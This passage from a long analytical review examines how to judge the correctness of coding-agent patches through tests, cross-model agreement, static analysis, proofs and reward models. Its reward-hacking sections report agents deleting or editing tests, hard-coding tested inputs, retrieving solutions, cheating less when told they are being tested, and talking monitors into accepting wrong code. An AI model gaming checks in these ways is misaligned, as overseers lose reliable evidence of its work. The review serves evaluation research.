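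| Qwen3-32B | 0.745 | 0.599 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.738 | 0.688 | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.751 | 0.588 | 0.770 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.764 | 0.673 | 0.791 |
| Average | 0.752 | 0.655 | 0.776 |

Self-written tests ranked programs better than token entropy for every model, and adding the other signals improved the average only slightly. On one problem set, removing the tests from Qwen3-Coder-30B's combined score lowered the AUROC from 0.748 to 0.617, while removing either of the other signals lowered it by less than 0.01. On the easier problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, Qwen3-14B's token entropy alone reached 0.813, higher than the combined score's 0.792.

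The setting differs from agent work in three ways that probably explain much of the contrast with Chen and colleagues' results. A short problem usually specifies exactly what the function should do, so there is less to misread than in a typical issue. The model wrote the tests without seeing the program, so it couldn't copy the program's mistakes into them. And nobody revised the program after a failure, so the failure still counted against it. A team could recreate the last two conditions by having a fresh session write tests from the issue and hiding them from the agent that writes the patch. This wouldn't help with a misreading that the model makes every time.

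### Agreement as a measure of confidence

When an agent misreads a task, the mistake enters its tests through the expected outputs. One way to avoid this is to run several programs on the same inputs and check whether they agree, without writing any expected outputs. CodeT, a method from 2022, is an early version of this idea. A model writes many programs and tests, and CodeT favours programs that pass many of the tests and behave like many of the other programs.

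Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, turn agreement into a confidence score:

1. Ask the model for n programs that fulfil the same request.
2. Ask it for m test inputs, without expected outputs.
3. Run every program on every input and record the outputs.
4. Put programs in the same group if their outputs match on all inputs.
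5. Use the largest group's share of the n programs as the confidence. If it reaches a chosen threshold τ, return a program from that group. Otherwise give no answer.

confidence = programs in the largest group ÷ n

Suppose a model writes 100 programs for the ticket rule, of which 62 accept an order of 10, 30 reject it, and 8 crash on every input. The confidence is 62% if the test inputs include an order of 10. Otherwise the first two groups look the same, and the confidence rises to 92%. If two programs differ on 1% of inputs, a set of 100 random inputs misses the difference 37% of the time, and a set of 300 misses it 5% of the time, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound.

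The observed share is also subject to luck, because another 100 programs would split differently. Let C be the true share, meaning the probability that a new program from the model behaves like those in the group. If C is below the threshold, the chance that the observed share reaches the threshold anyway is limited by:

Pr(observed share ≥ τ) ≤ e^(−nD)

D = τ ln(τ ÷ C) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ) ÷ (1 − C))

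With 100 programs, a threshold of 57% and a true share of 37%, D is about 0.082 and the chance is at most 0.03%. Ravuri and Amarasinghe give a chance of about one in a million for the same 20-point gap, but that figure requires a more extreme threshold, such as 95% with a true share of 75%.

The bound limits only sampling error in the group's share, not the chance that the test inputs miss a difference between solutions or that the group is wrong. If a model misreads "up to 10" nine times out of ten, a larger sample only makes it more certain that confidence in the wrong program will be close to 90%.

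Ravuri and Amarasinghe tested the method on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, with 50 programs each from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. On average, about 65% of the programs were wrong. Returning a program from the largest group without applying a threshold lowered the error rate to about 49%. With one threshold, the method returned a program for 36.8% of the problems, with an error rate of 2%. With a stricter threshold, it returned one for 15.6% and made no errors. These figures exclude problems with several valid answers, where correct programs can disagree.

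The error-free 15.6% is 33 problems. By the 3/n rule, 33 successes in a row show only that the error rate is below about 9%, and even that bound is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing which answers were wrong.

The remaining errors support the concern about shared misreadings. On HumanEval, GPT-4o gave confident wrong answers to four problems, and it had misunderstood the request each time. When the researchers added one clarifying sentence to each problem, the model solved all four with high confidence. On LiveCodeBench, the remaining errors were mostly overlooked constraints and unsuitable algorithms, not random slips.

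Agreement between solutions is also hard to measure in practice for coding agents, because a hundred attempts at a repository task would be expensive and many patches change behaviour that doesn't reduce to one input and one output.

### The same wrong patch on every run

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, five times per task. Mehta uses the term "silent semantic failure" for cases where a model submits a patch on all five runs of a task and none of the patches passes the hidden tests. Someone who sees only that the agent finished every run would notice nothing unusual.

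| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that resolved the task | Tasks with a silent semantic failure | Share of unresolved runs from those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

A model that always submits a patch isn't necessarily more reliable. GPT-5 submitted one on every run and Gemini on only 70% of runs, yet Gemini resolved slightly more tasks. The confidence intervals for their resolve rates overlap, so the data don't establish that Gemini is better.

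For most tasks, either all five of a model's runs succeeded or none did. In one task, for example, the astronomy library Astropy silently converted a certain kind of array to another type when a user added it to a table. The reference solution removes that conversion. Claude kept it and added a warning on all five runs, and GPT-5 made the same mistake on all five of its runs. A test that checked for the warning would have passed every time, even though the solutions were wrong.

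The figures show that the five wrong patches for a task are similar, but they don't support Mehta's description of them as nearly identical. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, the patches averaged 0.80 to 0.91 depending on the model, compared with 0.48 to 0.57 for patches from different tasks. Some of that gap is expected because two patches for the same task tend to change the same files.

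Getting a similar patch when rerunning the agent also seems to be weak evidence that the patch is right. The text of the wrong patches overlapped by an average of 0.18 to 0.39, about the same as the 0.13 to 0.42 for each model's patches on all tasks.

Two prompts intended to prevent misreadings had little effect, consistent with what Chen and colleagues found. One told the model to state its understanding of the bug before editing. With this prompt, Claude's resolve rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. The other told GPT-5 to write and run a failing test first. Its resolve rate was then 44.0%, and its silent semantic failures fell from 19 tasks to 16. An agent that has misunderstood the bug will describe or test for the wrong bug.

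Faulty hidden tests may explain some of these failures. No model solved eight of the 50 tasks on any run, which is also what would happen if the tests for those tasks rejected correct patches. OpenAI's audit found material faults in at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, although these eight may not be among them.

Mehta also tested whether agents notice that there is nothing to fix. For ten tasks, the repository already contained the reference solution when the agent started, but the agent still received the original bug report. The right response was to try to reproduce the bug, find it gone, and submit no change. All four models submitted changes on most of their 50 runs, from 60% for GPT-5 to 90% for the worst model. The count includes any change, so some of the edits may have been harmless. Even so, a repeated decision to edit the code was not good evidence that the code needed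 editing, because the models made that decision on most runs when it didn't.

### Agreement between different authors

Programs by different authors might not share misreadings the way repeated runs of one model can. Engineers of safety-critical systems hoped this would be true of human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails on 1% of inputs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about 0.03% of inputs.

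In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together, and the researchers ran every version on a million generated inputs. Individually the versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and different people went wrong on them. Working separately from the same specification therefore does not by itself make people's mistakes independent.

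Language models show a similar mix of shared and separate mistakes. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, drew six programs per problem from each of two small models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, on easy LiveCodeBench problems. Among problems where at least three of the six programs were wrong, five or six programs shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of problems for GLM and 49% for Qwen. When three programs came from each model, this happened in only 6% of the problems.

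To use this disagreement, Wei and colleagues group programs by their outputs, as in functional clustering, but average the groups' shares across models before measuring how spread out they are:

ensemble semantic entropy = −sum over groups of p ln p

Here p is a group's average share. Suppose one model always accepts an order of 10 tickets and another always rejects it. Each model's samples are consistent, so its own entropy is 0. Together, the two models' samples form two groups with a share of one half each, and the entropy is 0.69. The score can therefore detect a conflict that would not show up in repeated samples from either model alone. If both models wrongly reject the order, the entropy is 0 again and the score does not detect the error.

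Wei and colleagues then accepted a program only when the entropy was below a cutoff, which they set so that 5% of wrong programs were accepted. The likelihood ratio of acceptance is the share of correct programs accepted divided by that 5%.

| Main model | Correct programs accepted, one model | Correct programs accepted, two models | Likelihood ratio, one model | Likelihood ratio, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
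| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 72% | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 18% | 49% | 3.6 | 9.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 41% | 60% | 8.1 | 12.1 |

These gains are large, and even the single-model ratios are well above the 1.4 for a completion report. But the problems are short and each has one correct behaviour, so agreement is easier to measure and more meaningful than on a repository task. For the larger gpt-oss-120B, adding a second model barely changed the correlation between entropy and correctness.

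Mehta's results suggest that the benefit would be smaller on repository tasks. The reported overlap implies that about 17 of GPT-5's 19 silent semantic failures were on tasks where Llama 4 also failed this way. Chance alone would produce about 12 or 13, because Llama 4 had such failures on 33 of the 50 tasks. The two models' patches may still behave differently, and comparing them would then reveal a problem. A comparison probably wouldn't reveal the error on the Astropy task, because Claude and GPT-5 misread the issue in the same way.

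More elaborate ways of counting votes have the same limit. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs several candidate reference programs on around a thousand random inputs and estimates each program's error rate from its pattern of agreement with the others. The most reliable program then supplies the expected outputs for testing new code. With GPT-5.2 on 182 LiveCodeBench problems, feedback wrongly faulted correct code 14.0 times on average, compared with 113.2 times under an existing self-correction method. In principle, the estimate can favour a minority of programs over the majority. However, the statistical model assumes that the programs' errors are independent given the reliable behaviour on an input, and a shared misreading violates that assumption.

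### Expected results from outside the agent

The alternative is to take the expected result from a source that doesn't depend on the agent's reading of the request. For the ticket rule, an example in the issue or a one-line answer from the issue's author would be enough. Larger projects often have an official test suite, an established program that does the same job, or an older version whose behaviour the new one should match.

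Zeng and colleagues compared passing and failing runs of the same steps in their benchmark of long, multi-step tasks, and found that the runs differed mainly in what the agents had checked their work against. One step required agents to implement TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 built BoGo, a conformance suite for TLS, from packages available in its workspace, fixed the bugs that the suite exposed, and passed. In another, Gemini 4 Argon tested its code only against OpenSSL, a widely used TLS implementation, and failed. Both BoGo and OpenSSL are independent of the agent, so independence alone can't explain the different results. BoGo probably covered more of the protocol, since a successful connection to a program that follows the protocol correctly exercises only part of it.

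Coverage was also the problem in a task to build a CSS layout engine, the part of a browser that positions the elements of a page. Claude Fable 5.1's engine passed every public test but gave the wrong size to floats, which are elements that other content flows around. The public tests were independent of the agent, but only two of them covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. An agent could have noticed that the public suite had few tests for floats and looked for more cases in the CSS specification.

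A comparison can expose a mistake even when nobody has written down the correct output. One task involved DWARF, a format that debuggers use to relate a compiled program to its source code. In a passing run, the agent compiled each program with both version 4 and version 5 of the format and compared the results, since the two should describe the same program. This check exposes an error that Claude Fable 5.1 left in place in a failing run.

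In another task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. An agent in another run made the same upgrade, but then compared the application's responses with those of the original, noticed the difference and reversed the change. This second agent, which passed, found the mistake by checking against behaviour it hadn't defined itself. These are single runs, some by different models, so they illustrate the value of an outside check but don't measure it.

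## Passing the tests without solving the task

An official test suite isn't based on an agent's misreading of a request, so it can expose the error, but only if the agent leaves the suite alone. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a developer whose coding assistant deleted a file of failing tests instead of fixing the bug. With those tests gone, the rest of the suite could pass while the bug remained. Cases like this violate premise 4 of the argument for trusting execution, that the agent can change the result only by improving the program.

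### Reward hacking, honest false passes and overfitting

Reward hacking means getting a passing result or a reward without doing the intended task. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Coding agents are often rewarded for passing tests.

Take the rule that a customer can order up to 10 tickets. If the visible tests try only orders of 3, 5 and 12, wrong code could pass them in several ways:

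- The agent misreads the rule as "fewer than 10", and no test tries an order of 10. This is an honest false pass.
- The agent adjusts its code until the three tests pass and ends up with a limit of 6. This is overfitting to visible tests.
- The agent deletes the test for 12, or writes code that recognises the three orders and returns the expected answers. This is reward hacking.

Overfitting and reward hacking can be hard to tell apart, because a log may not show whether an agent fitted its code to the tests on purpose. *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team's paper on rewards for coding agents, treats reward hacking as a false pass that the agent gets by actively exploiting a weakness. But its examples include looking up a project's original fix, and a copied fix may work. Someone who only wants the bug gone may not mind, but in a benchmark or in training the pass is misleading, because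 the agent gets credit for someone else's solution.

### How the pursuit of a pass weakens the evidence

The illustrative suite from earlier passes 95% of right patches and 20% of wrong ones. Suppose that when a patch fails, the agent makes it pass anyway in a share h of cases, without making it any more correct. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then:

likelihood ratio = (0.95 + 0.05h) ÷ (0.20 + 0.80h)

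| Failures turned into passes (h) | Right patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of being right after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 72% |
| 10% | 96% | 28% | 3.4 | 65% |
| 25% | 96% | 40% | 2.4 | 56% |
| 50% | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 47% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 35% |

Nearly all correct patches already pass, so almost all of the change comes from incorrect ones. At h = 50%, a pass raises the odds that a patch is correct only from 35:65 to about 57:65.

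An agent can also get a wrong patch past the tests without cheating, simply by trying repeatedly. If each new wrong patch had an independent 20% chance of passing, at least one of ten would pass 89% of the time. An agent's attempts usually resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but each extra attempt still makes it more likely that a wrong patch will pass.

### High scores on visible cases

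In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how well success on visible cases carries over to hidden ones. They asked coding agents to build, extend or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In the 50 runs that built an agent from scratch, the coding agent could test its work on two visible cases. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six hidden cases, and a language model graded the results against the stated requirements. Eleven runs ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones.

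Only one of those eleven had hard-coded its two visible cases, so outright gaming explains little of the drop. The hidden cases deliberately covered requirements that the visible ones left out. Many of the programs also barely worked. The researchers traced 270 runs of the hidden cases across these tasks, and 157 produced no valid result, nearly all because the program crashed or ran out of time.

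The tasks that involved improving an existing agent allow a cleaner comparison, because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. On average, the version with the best visible score gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote separate instructions for the task categories it could see, and the score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the hidden ones. Wang and colleagues found fitting to particular cases in 14 of the 25 runs on these tasks.

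### Shortcuts during training

The Qwen team studied shortcuts in Qwen-Turbo while the model was still learning from test results. They used an automated review to check the commands, edits and network access in its runs on tasks built from GitHub pull requests. The team had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. 60.0% of runs passed.

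| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with what the tests count as correct | 3.7% | 47.3% |

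Of the shortcuts, only retrieving the solution and looking up a fix were associated with above-average pass rates. *The Verification Horizon* interprets this as a sign that the precautions had removed much of the benefit of the other shortcuts. Agents may also turn to tampering when they are already failing, which would lower the pass rate for tampering regardless of how well it worked. All the correlations are weak, between −0.11 and 0.05.

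A behaviour with a low pass rate can still account for many passes. Runs that overfitted to visible tests produced about 26% of all passes because they were so common, while runs that retrieved the solution produced about 5%.

The team then introduced two countermeasures. A quality judge screened out tasks with unclear descriptions or tests that didn't match them. A monitor searched each run's log for known shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one. Between stretches of training, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The paper's introduction credits both measures with cutting the share of runs that passed with a flagged shortcut from 28.57% to 0.56%. However, the published comparison is between training with and without the monitor.

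| Average over three SWE-bench variants | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor scored almost eight points higher on the tests than the model trained with it, but 42% of its passes involved a flagged shortcut. Late in training, its pass rate could stay high even as its rate of clean passes fell sharply, so the tests were no longer a reliable measure of its work.

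The drop to 0.56% probably overstates the improvement. The same monitor that penalised shortcuts in training also counted them afterwards, so the model may have learned to avoid the shortcuts it checked for and kept using others. A review that played no part in training would be better evidence. Even when an agent takes no shortcuts, its code can pass the tests and still be wrong.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

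On an ordinary benchmark, an agent that games the tests can get the same result as one that solves the task. Zhong and colleagues distinguished the two by making the tests contradict the task. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench. In the "one-off" version, a test requires one wrong value, such as 3 where the correct count is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two incompatible results. The researchers instructed the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so an agent that follows the instructions should never pass.

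GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. An agent might take a single odd test as a correction to the description, which could explain part of the 76%. It can't explain passes on the conflicting repository tasks, where the tests contradict each other. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of those tasks and o3 passed 49%.

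Zhong and colleagues sorted the methods into four categories: editing the tests, treating the tested inputs as special cases, changing how the program compares values, and recording earlier calls so that the same input can give different results. On the conflicting repository tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

If GPT-5 turned failures into passes this often in ordinary work, h would be 54% and the likelihood ratio of a pass on the illustrative suite would drop from 4.75 to about 1.5. The true effect may be smaller, because models cheated more on tasks that were easy in their original form, while failures in ordinary work come mostly from hard tasks.

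Stricter instructions reduced reward hacking much more on short problems than in repositories. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, changing the wording of the prompt cut GPT-5's reward-hacking rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting repository tasks, a strict prompt lowered it only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent flag a repository task for a person and stop reduced the rate further, from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, though it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Some reward hacking may therefore occur because the agent has no acceptable way to report failure.

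### Rates for 2026 models

Newer models still cheat on tests like these. *Section 4a* summarizes part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on its tests of the model. Mythos Preview had a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt against hacking, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

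The figures from training are much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often models were rewarded after seeking answers or hidden tests outside the task's own materials. In a large group of coding environments, this happened in about 0.06% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common, and in the environments used for both Mythos 5.1 and the most recent earlier models, an automated judge flagged them in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model. The rate of rewarded cheating was therefore low in large part because the environments often gave such attempts no reward.

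The 37.5% and the 0.06% don't conflict, because the first is a share of tasks with no honest solution, while the second is a share of all training episodes and covers only one kind of cheating.

A model may also behave better when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative experiments in which a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Across a set of environments built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But on an ordinary benchmark task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw. Its low rate in the purpose-built tests may therefore understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

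### Protected grading

Zeng and colleagues designed the graders for their multi-step benchmark assuming that an agent's code might be hostile. Before release, they attacked early versions of the graders, and several attacks earned a full pass. Their defences and those used by others fall into a few general kinds.

| Defence | What it guards against | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Code fitted to known cases | Faults that the hidden tests also miss |
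| Inputs that change between runs | Stored answers | Faults on inputs that no run includes |
| A grader and score that the agent cannot write to | Altered tests or results | Special treatment of inputs the agent has seen |
| Rebuilding the program from source | Planted or leftover compiled files | Wrong or copied source code |
| Review of the log | Copied solutions and edited tests | Shortcuts with a plausible explanation |

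One early grader in the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues measured a 194-fold speedup for an encryption function, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution. The program was returning stored results for repeated inputs. Changing the inputs on every timed call prevented this.

In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. When the agents could read the tests but not change them, their performance on ordinary tasks recovered. They could no longer edit the tests, but they could still write code that special-cased them. Many tasks in the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues combine the two approaches by giving the agent public checks and grading its work on different, hidden cases.

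Reviewing the log is the main defence against copied solutions, since a copied fix can pass any fair test, but reviewers miss some cheating. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, acting as monitors, caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on impossible LiveCodeBench problems. On repository tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. One task was to stop Django's MySQL code from using outdated setting names, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as backward compatibility. The monitor accepted this explanation, although the code did the opposite of what the task required.

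### Hidden tests under repeated use

Even if an agent never sees the hidden tests, training on their results can teach it to exploit their gaps, because rewarding every pass also reinforces mistakes that the tests don't catch. Choosing among models or patches by their hidden-test scores has a similar effect. The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as models become more capable.

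Luck alone wears tests out slowly. Suppose someone submits up to m programs to the same n hidden tests, learns only whether each program passed them all, and stops at the first pass. The chance that a program with a failure rate of p or more gets through is at most m(1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% extends the 3/n bound:

p ≈ (3 + ln m) ÷ n

With 1,000 tests, the bound rises from 0.3% for a single program to about 1% for 1,000 programs. The bound for 1,000 programs relies on the same assumptions as the original and also requires that nobody learns which individual tests failed, since that would make it easier to fit a program to those tests.

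Systematic gaps are more serious because a patch that ignores an untested requirement can pass every time, and training can reinforce the omission however many tests there are. Anthropic found a related problem in environments that train models to operate a computer through its graphical interface. Older, less capable models had helped check these environments and missed some of the hacks that later models found. An audit concluded that about half of the environments rewarded hacking or left openings for it, and the company temporarily removed them from future training. The hacking also spread to computer tasks unlike those in training, where Mythos 5.1 hacked in around 15% of runs.

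The objection therefore applies most strongly to benchmarks and training environments whose results are used to choose or train models. It applies less to a test that someone writes for one issue and uses once, because no model has trained on its result. But an agent can bring general habits, such as special-casing, to a test it has never seen, so a new test still needs a grader that the agent can't alter. Monitors can also become less effective when models are trained against them, which is why the Qwen team kept adding new shortcuts to its list during training.

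## Static analysis and judges that do not run the code

Static analysis examines source code without running it, so it can provide some evidence about the many code changes that have no tests. Language models can also judge a patch by reading it, and several recent projects have measured how often their judgments are correct.

### What static analysis can establish

The common tools look for different things:

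- A compiler checks that code follows the rules of the language and translates it into a form that a machine can run.
- A type checker looks for operations that receive the wrong kind of value, such as a division by a piece of text.
- A linter looks for patterns that are often mistakes or poor style, such as a variable that nothing uses.
- A security analyser looks for dangerous patterns. The more elaborate ones trace whether text from a user can reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query.

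In Django's username bug, the faulty `$` and the correct `\Z` are both valid text inside a pattern, so a compiler and a type checker would accept either. A linter rule against `$` in validation patterns would catch the bug, but it would also flag patterns in which a final line break does no harm. The rule would raise the linter's recall, which is the share of defective programs that it flags, but the false alarms could lower its precision, which is the share of flagged programs that are defective.

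No tool can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever do a particular thing, so tool builders must choose which mistakes to tolerate. An analysis is called sound if it never misses an error of the kind it covers, but sound analyses usually raise many false alarms. Most linters miss some errors to keep the number of warnings manageable.

### What a warning and a clean result are worth

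Suppose 35% of patches are right, and a type checker reports a new error in 1% of right patches and 15% of wrong ones. An error has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 15 and lowers the chance that a patch is right from 35% to 3.5%. A clean result has a ratio of 99 ÷ 85, or about 1.2, and raises the chance only to 39%, because 85% of wrong patches also get a clean result.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) points out that a program that doesn't compile is always functionally incorrect, so a failed compilation has a likelihood ratio of zero for correctness. Successful compilation is much weaker evidence that a program works. In the paper's experiments, forcing models to write only well-typed code reduced compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, and more programs worked. But preventing a type error doesn't necessarily correct the mistake behind it. *The Alignment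 Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports a later attempt to replicate these results, in which models produced significantly more working programs without the constraint.

The 1% and 15% above are invented, and a warning is of little use if correct code triggers it as often as incorrect code. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested this for security warnings from the analysers Semgrep and Bandit. They had three models write Python programs for three benchmarks and compared the alerts with each benchmark's security verdict, which came from tests, real exploits or a model acting as judge. The table covers working programs by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and its last column is calculated from the published counts.

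| Benchmark | Working programs | Insecure overall | Insecure programs that were flagged | Insecure among flagged | Insecure among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% | 61.5% |
| BaxBench | 166 | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% | 42.2% |
| RiskyPy | 211 | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% | 27.3% |

On SecEvalPlus, programs with a clean scan were about as likely to be insecure as programs overall, because the analysers missed almost all of the weaknesses. On BaxBench, flagged programs were no more likely to be exploitable than unflagged ones, and the most common alert was for a network setting that the task required. RiskyPy's tasks were selected because their solutions set off the analysers, so nearly every program was flagged. A clean scan was therefore more informative than a flag, but only 22 programs got one.

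Alerts also become less informative once a model tries to remove them, much as test passes do when an agent pursues them. On RiskyPy, feeding the alerts back to the models significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but significantly improved security in only two. On BaxBench, models removed the required network setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first.

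### Warnings and failing patches

For ordinary bugs, the link between warnings and failure also looks weak. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) ran the linter Pylint on 65,663 LiveCodeBench solutions by 73 models. Passing and failing programs had considerably overlapping error and warning counts. On medium problems, Claude Opus 4's solutions averaged 0.64 Pylint errors each, and so did the subset that passed the tests. Passing solutions to hard problems by OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B averaged 44 warnings each. The study doesn't report how accurately any warning predicts failure, and a few rules could predict it well even if total counts don't.

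There is little evidence on repository patches by coding agents. *PAGENT* (2025) examines 769 failed patches by seven agents and finds that type errors were a frequent cause of failure. A repair tool based on program analysis fixed 29 of the 127 type-related failures from the three best agents. But every patch in the study had failed, so the study can't show how often correct patches would trigger the same warnings. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) has the opposite limitation, because it counts new issues in 1,210 agent pull requests that projects had merged. Neither study provides a likelihood ratio for a warning on an agent's patch.

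*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Meta in which an agent built on Llama models tried to repair 123 real test failures. The agent fixed 28.5% without feedback from tools, 34.1% with feedback from static analysis and 43.9% with feedback from test runs. With both kinds of feedback it fixed 42.3%, so static analysis added nothing measurable once the agent could see test results. The comparison favours tests, because the same tests decided whether a repair counted. It also measures how useful the feedback was for repair, so it is only indirect evidence of how well either method predicts whether a finished patch works.

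### Formal proof as the limiting case

Dismissing a warning takes stronger evidence than confirming it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) explains that a single run triggering the error confirms a bug, whereas dismissing the warning requires showing that no possible run can trigger it. The researchers collected 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. When language models made the final decision, every model dismissed some real bugs. The researchers then limited the models to preparing the relevant code for a sound analyser, which made the decision. This removed 49% to 64% of the false alarms, depending on the model, without dismissing any of the 40 bugs.

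A formal proof extends this kind of guarantee to any property someone can state precisely. A person or a model writes a specification, such as "the validator rejects every username that ends in a line break", and a proof that the code satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step. The proof covers every username, not just the ones a test tries. If the checker is sound, code that violates the specification can't get a valid proof, so a checked proof removes doubt that the code meets its specification, apart from some assumptions about the compiler and the machine. A failed proof attempt is much weaker evidence about the code, because many correct programs are hard to prove correct.

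The specification can still be wrong or incomplete. If it only requires a sorting function to return a sorted list, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. And if an agent misreads "up to 10" tickets as "fewer than 10", it can write that mistake into the specification and then prove that its incorrect code satisfies the specification.

In the earlier example with 2,000 patches, 975 of the 1,300 wrong patches came from misreadings that the agent's tests shared, and a pass on those tests raised confidence from 35% to 39%. Suppose the agent writes a specification with the same misreadings and proves its code against it. The proofs would rule out the other 325 wrong patches, but all 975 based on misreadings would get through. Even if every correct patch is proved, only 700 of the 1,675 proved patches, or 42%, would be correct. A proof against a specification written by someone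 who knows what the software should do would be far stronger evidence.

### Reward models that score a patch

No precise specification exists for most changes, so a judge has to work from the issue and the code. One kind of judge is a reward model, a model trained on past attempts to give each new one a score. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, trained one from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. It reads the log of an agent's run and answers YES (resolved) or NO (unresolved). The score comes from the probabilities of the two answers:

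score = p(YES) ÷ (p(YES) + p(NO))

SWE-RM's training labels came from tests, so it learned to predict test results, including any mistakes in them. It runs nothing itself, but the log it reads contains the output of commands that the agent ran, so its score may reflect some evidence from execution.

Researchers often evaluate such models by having them pick the best of several attempts at the same task. Shum and colleagues found that this can hide serious faults. Two early reward models improved the resolve rate by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but one had an AUROC of 0.764 and a calibration error of 0.077, while the other had 0.669 and 0.210. When the researchers used the scores as rewards to train an agent, the agent improved steadily with the better-calibrated model, but training collapsed with the other.

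For example, suppose a judge gives the right patch 0.9 and the wrong one 0.8 on an easy task, but 0.3 and 0.2 on a hard one. It picks the right patch both times. But someone who has only one patch per task and accepts any that scores above 0.5 would accept the wrong patch on the easy task and reject the right one on the hard task. Across the two tasks, the AUROC is only 0.75, because the wrong patch at 0.8 outranks the right one at 0.3. A user who receives one patch from a coding agent needs scores that are comparable across tasks.

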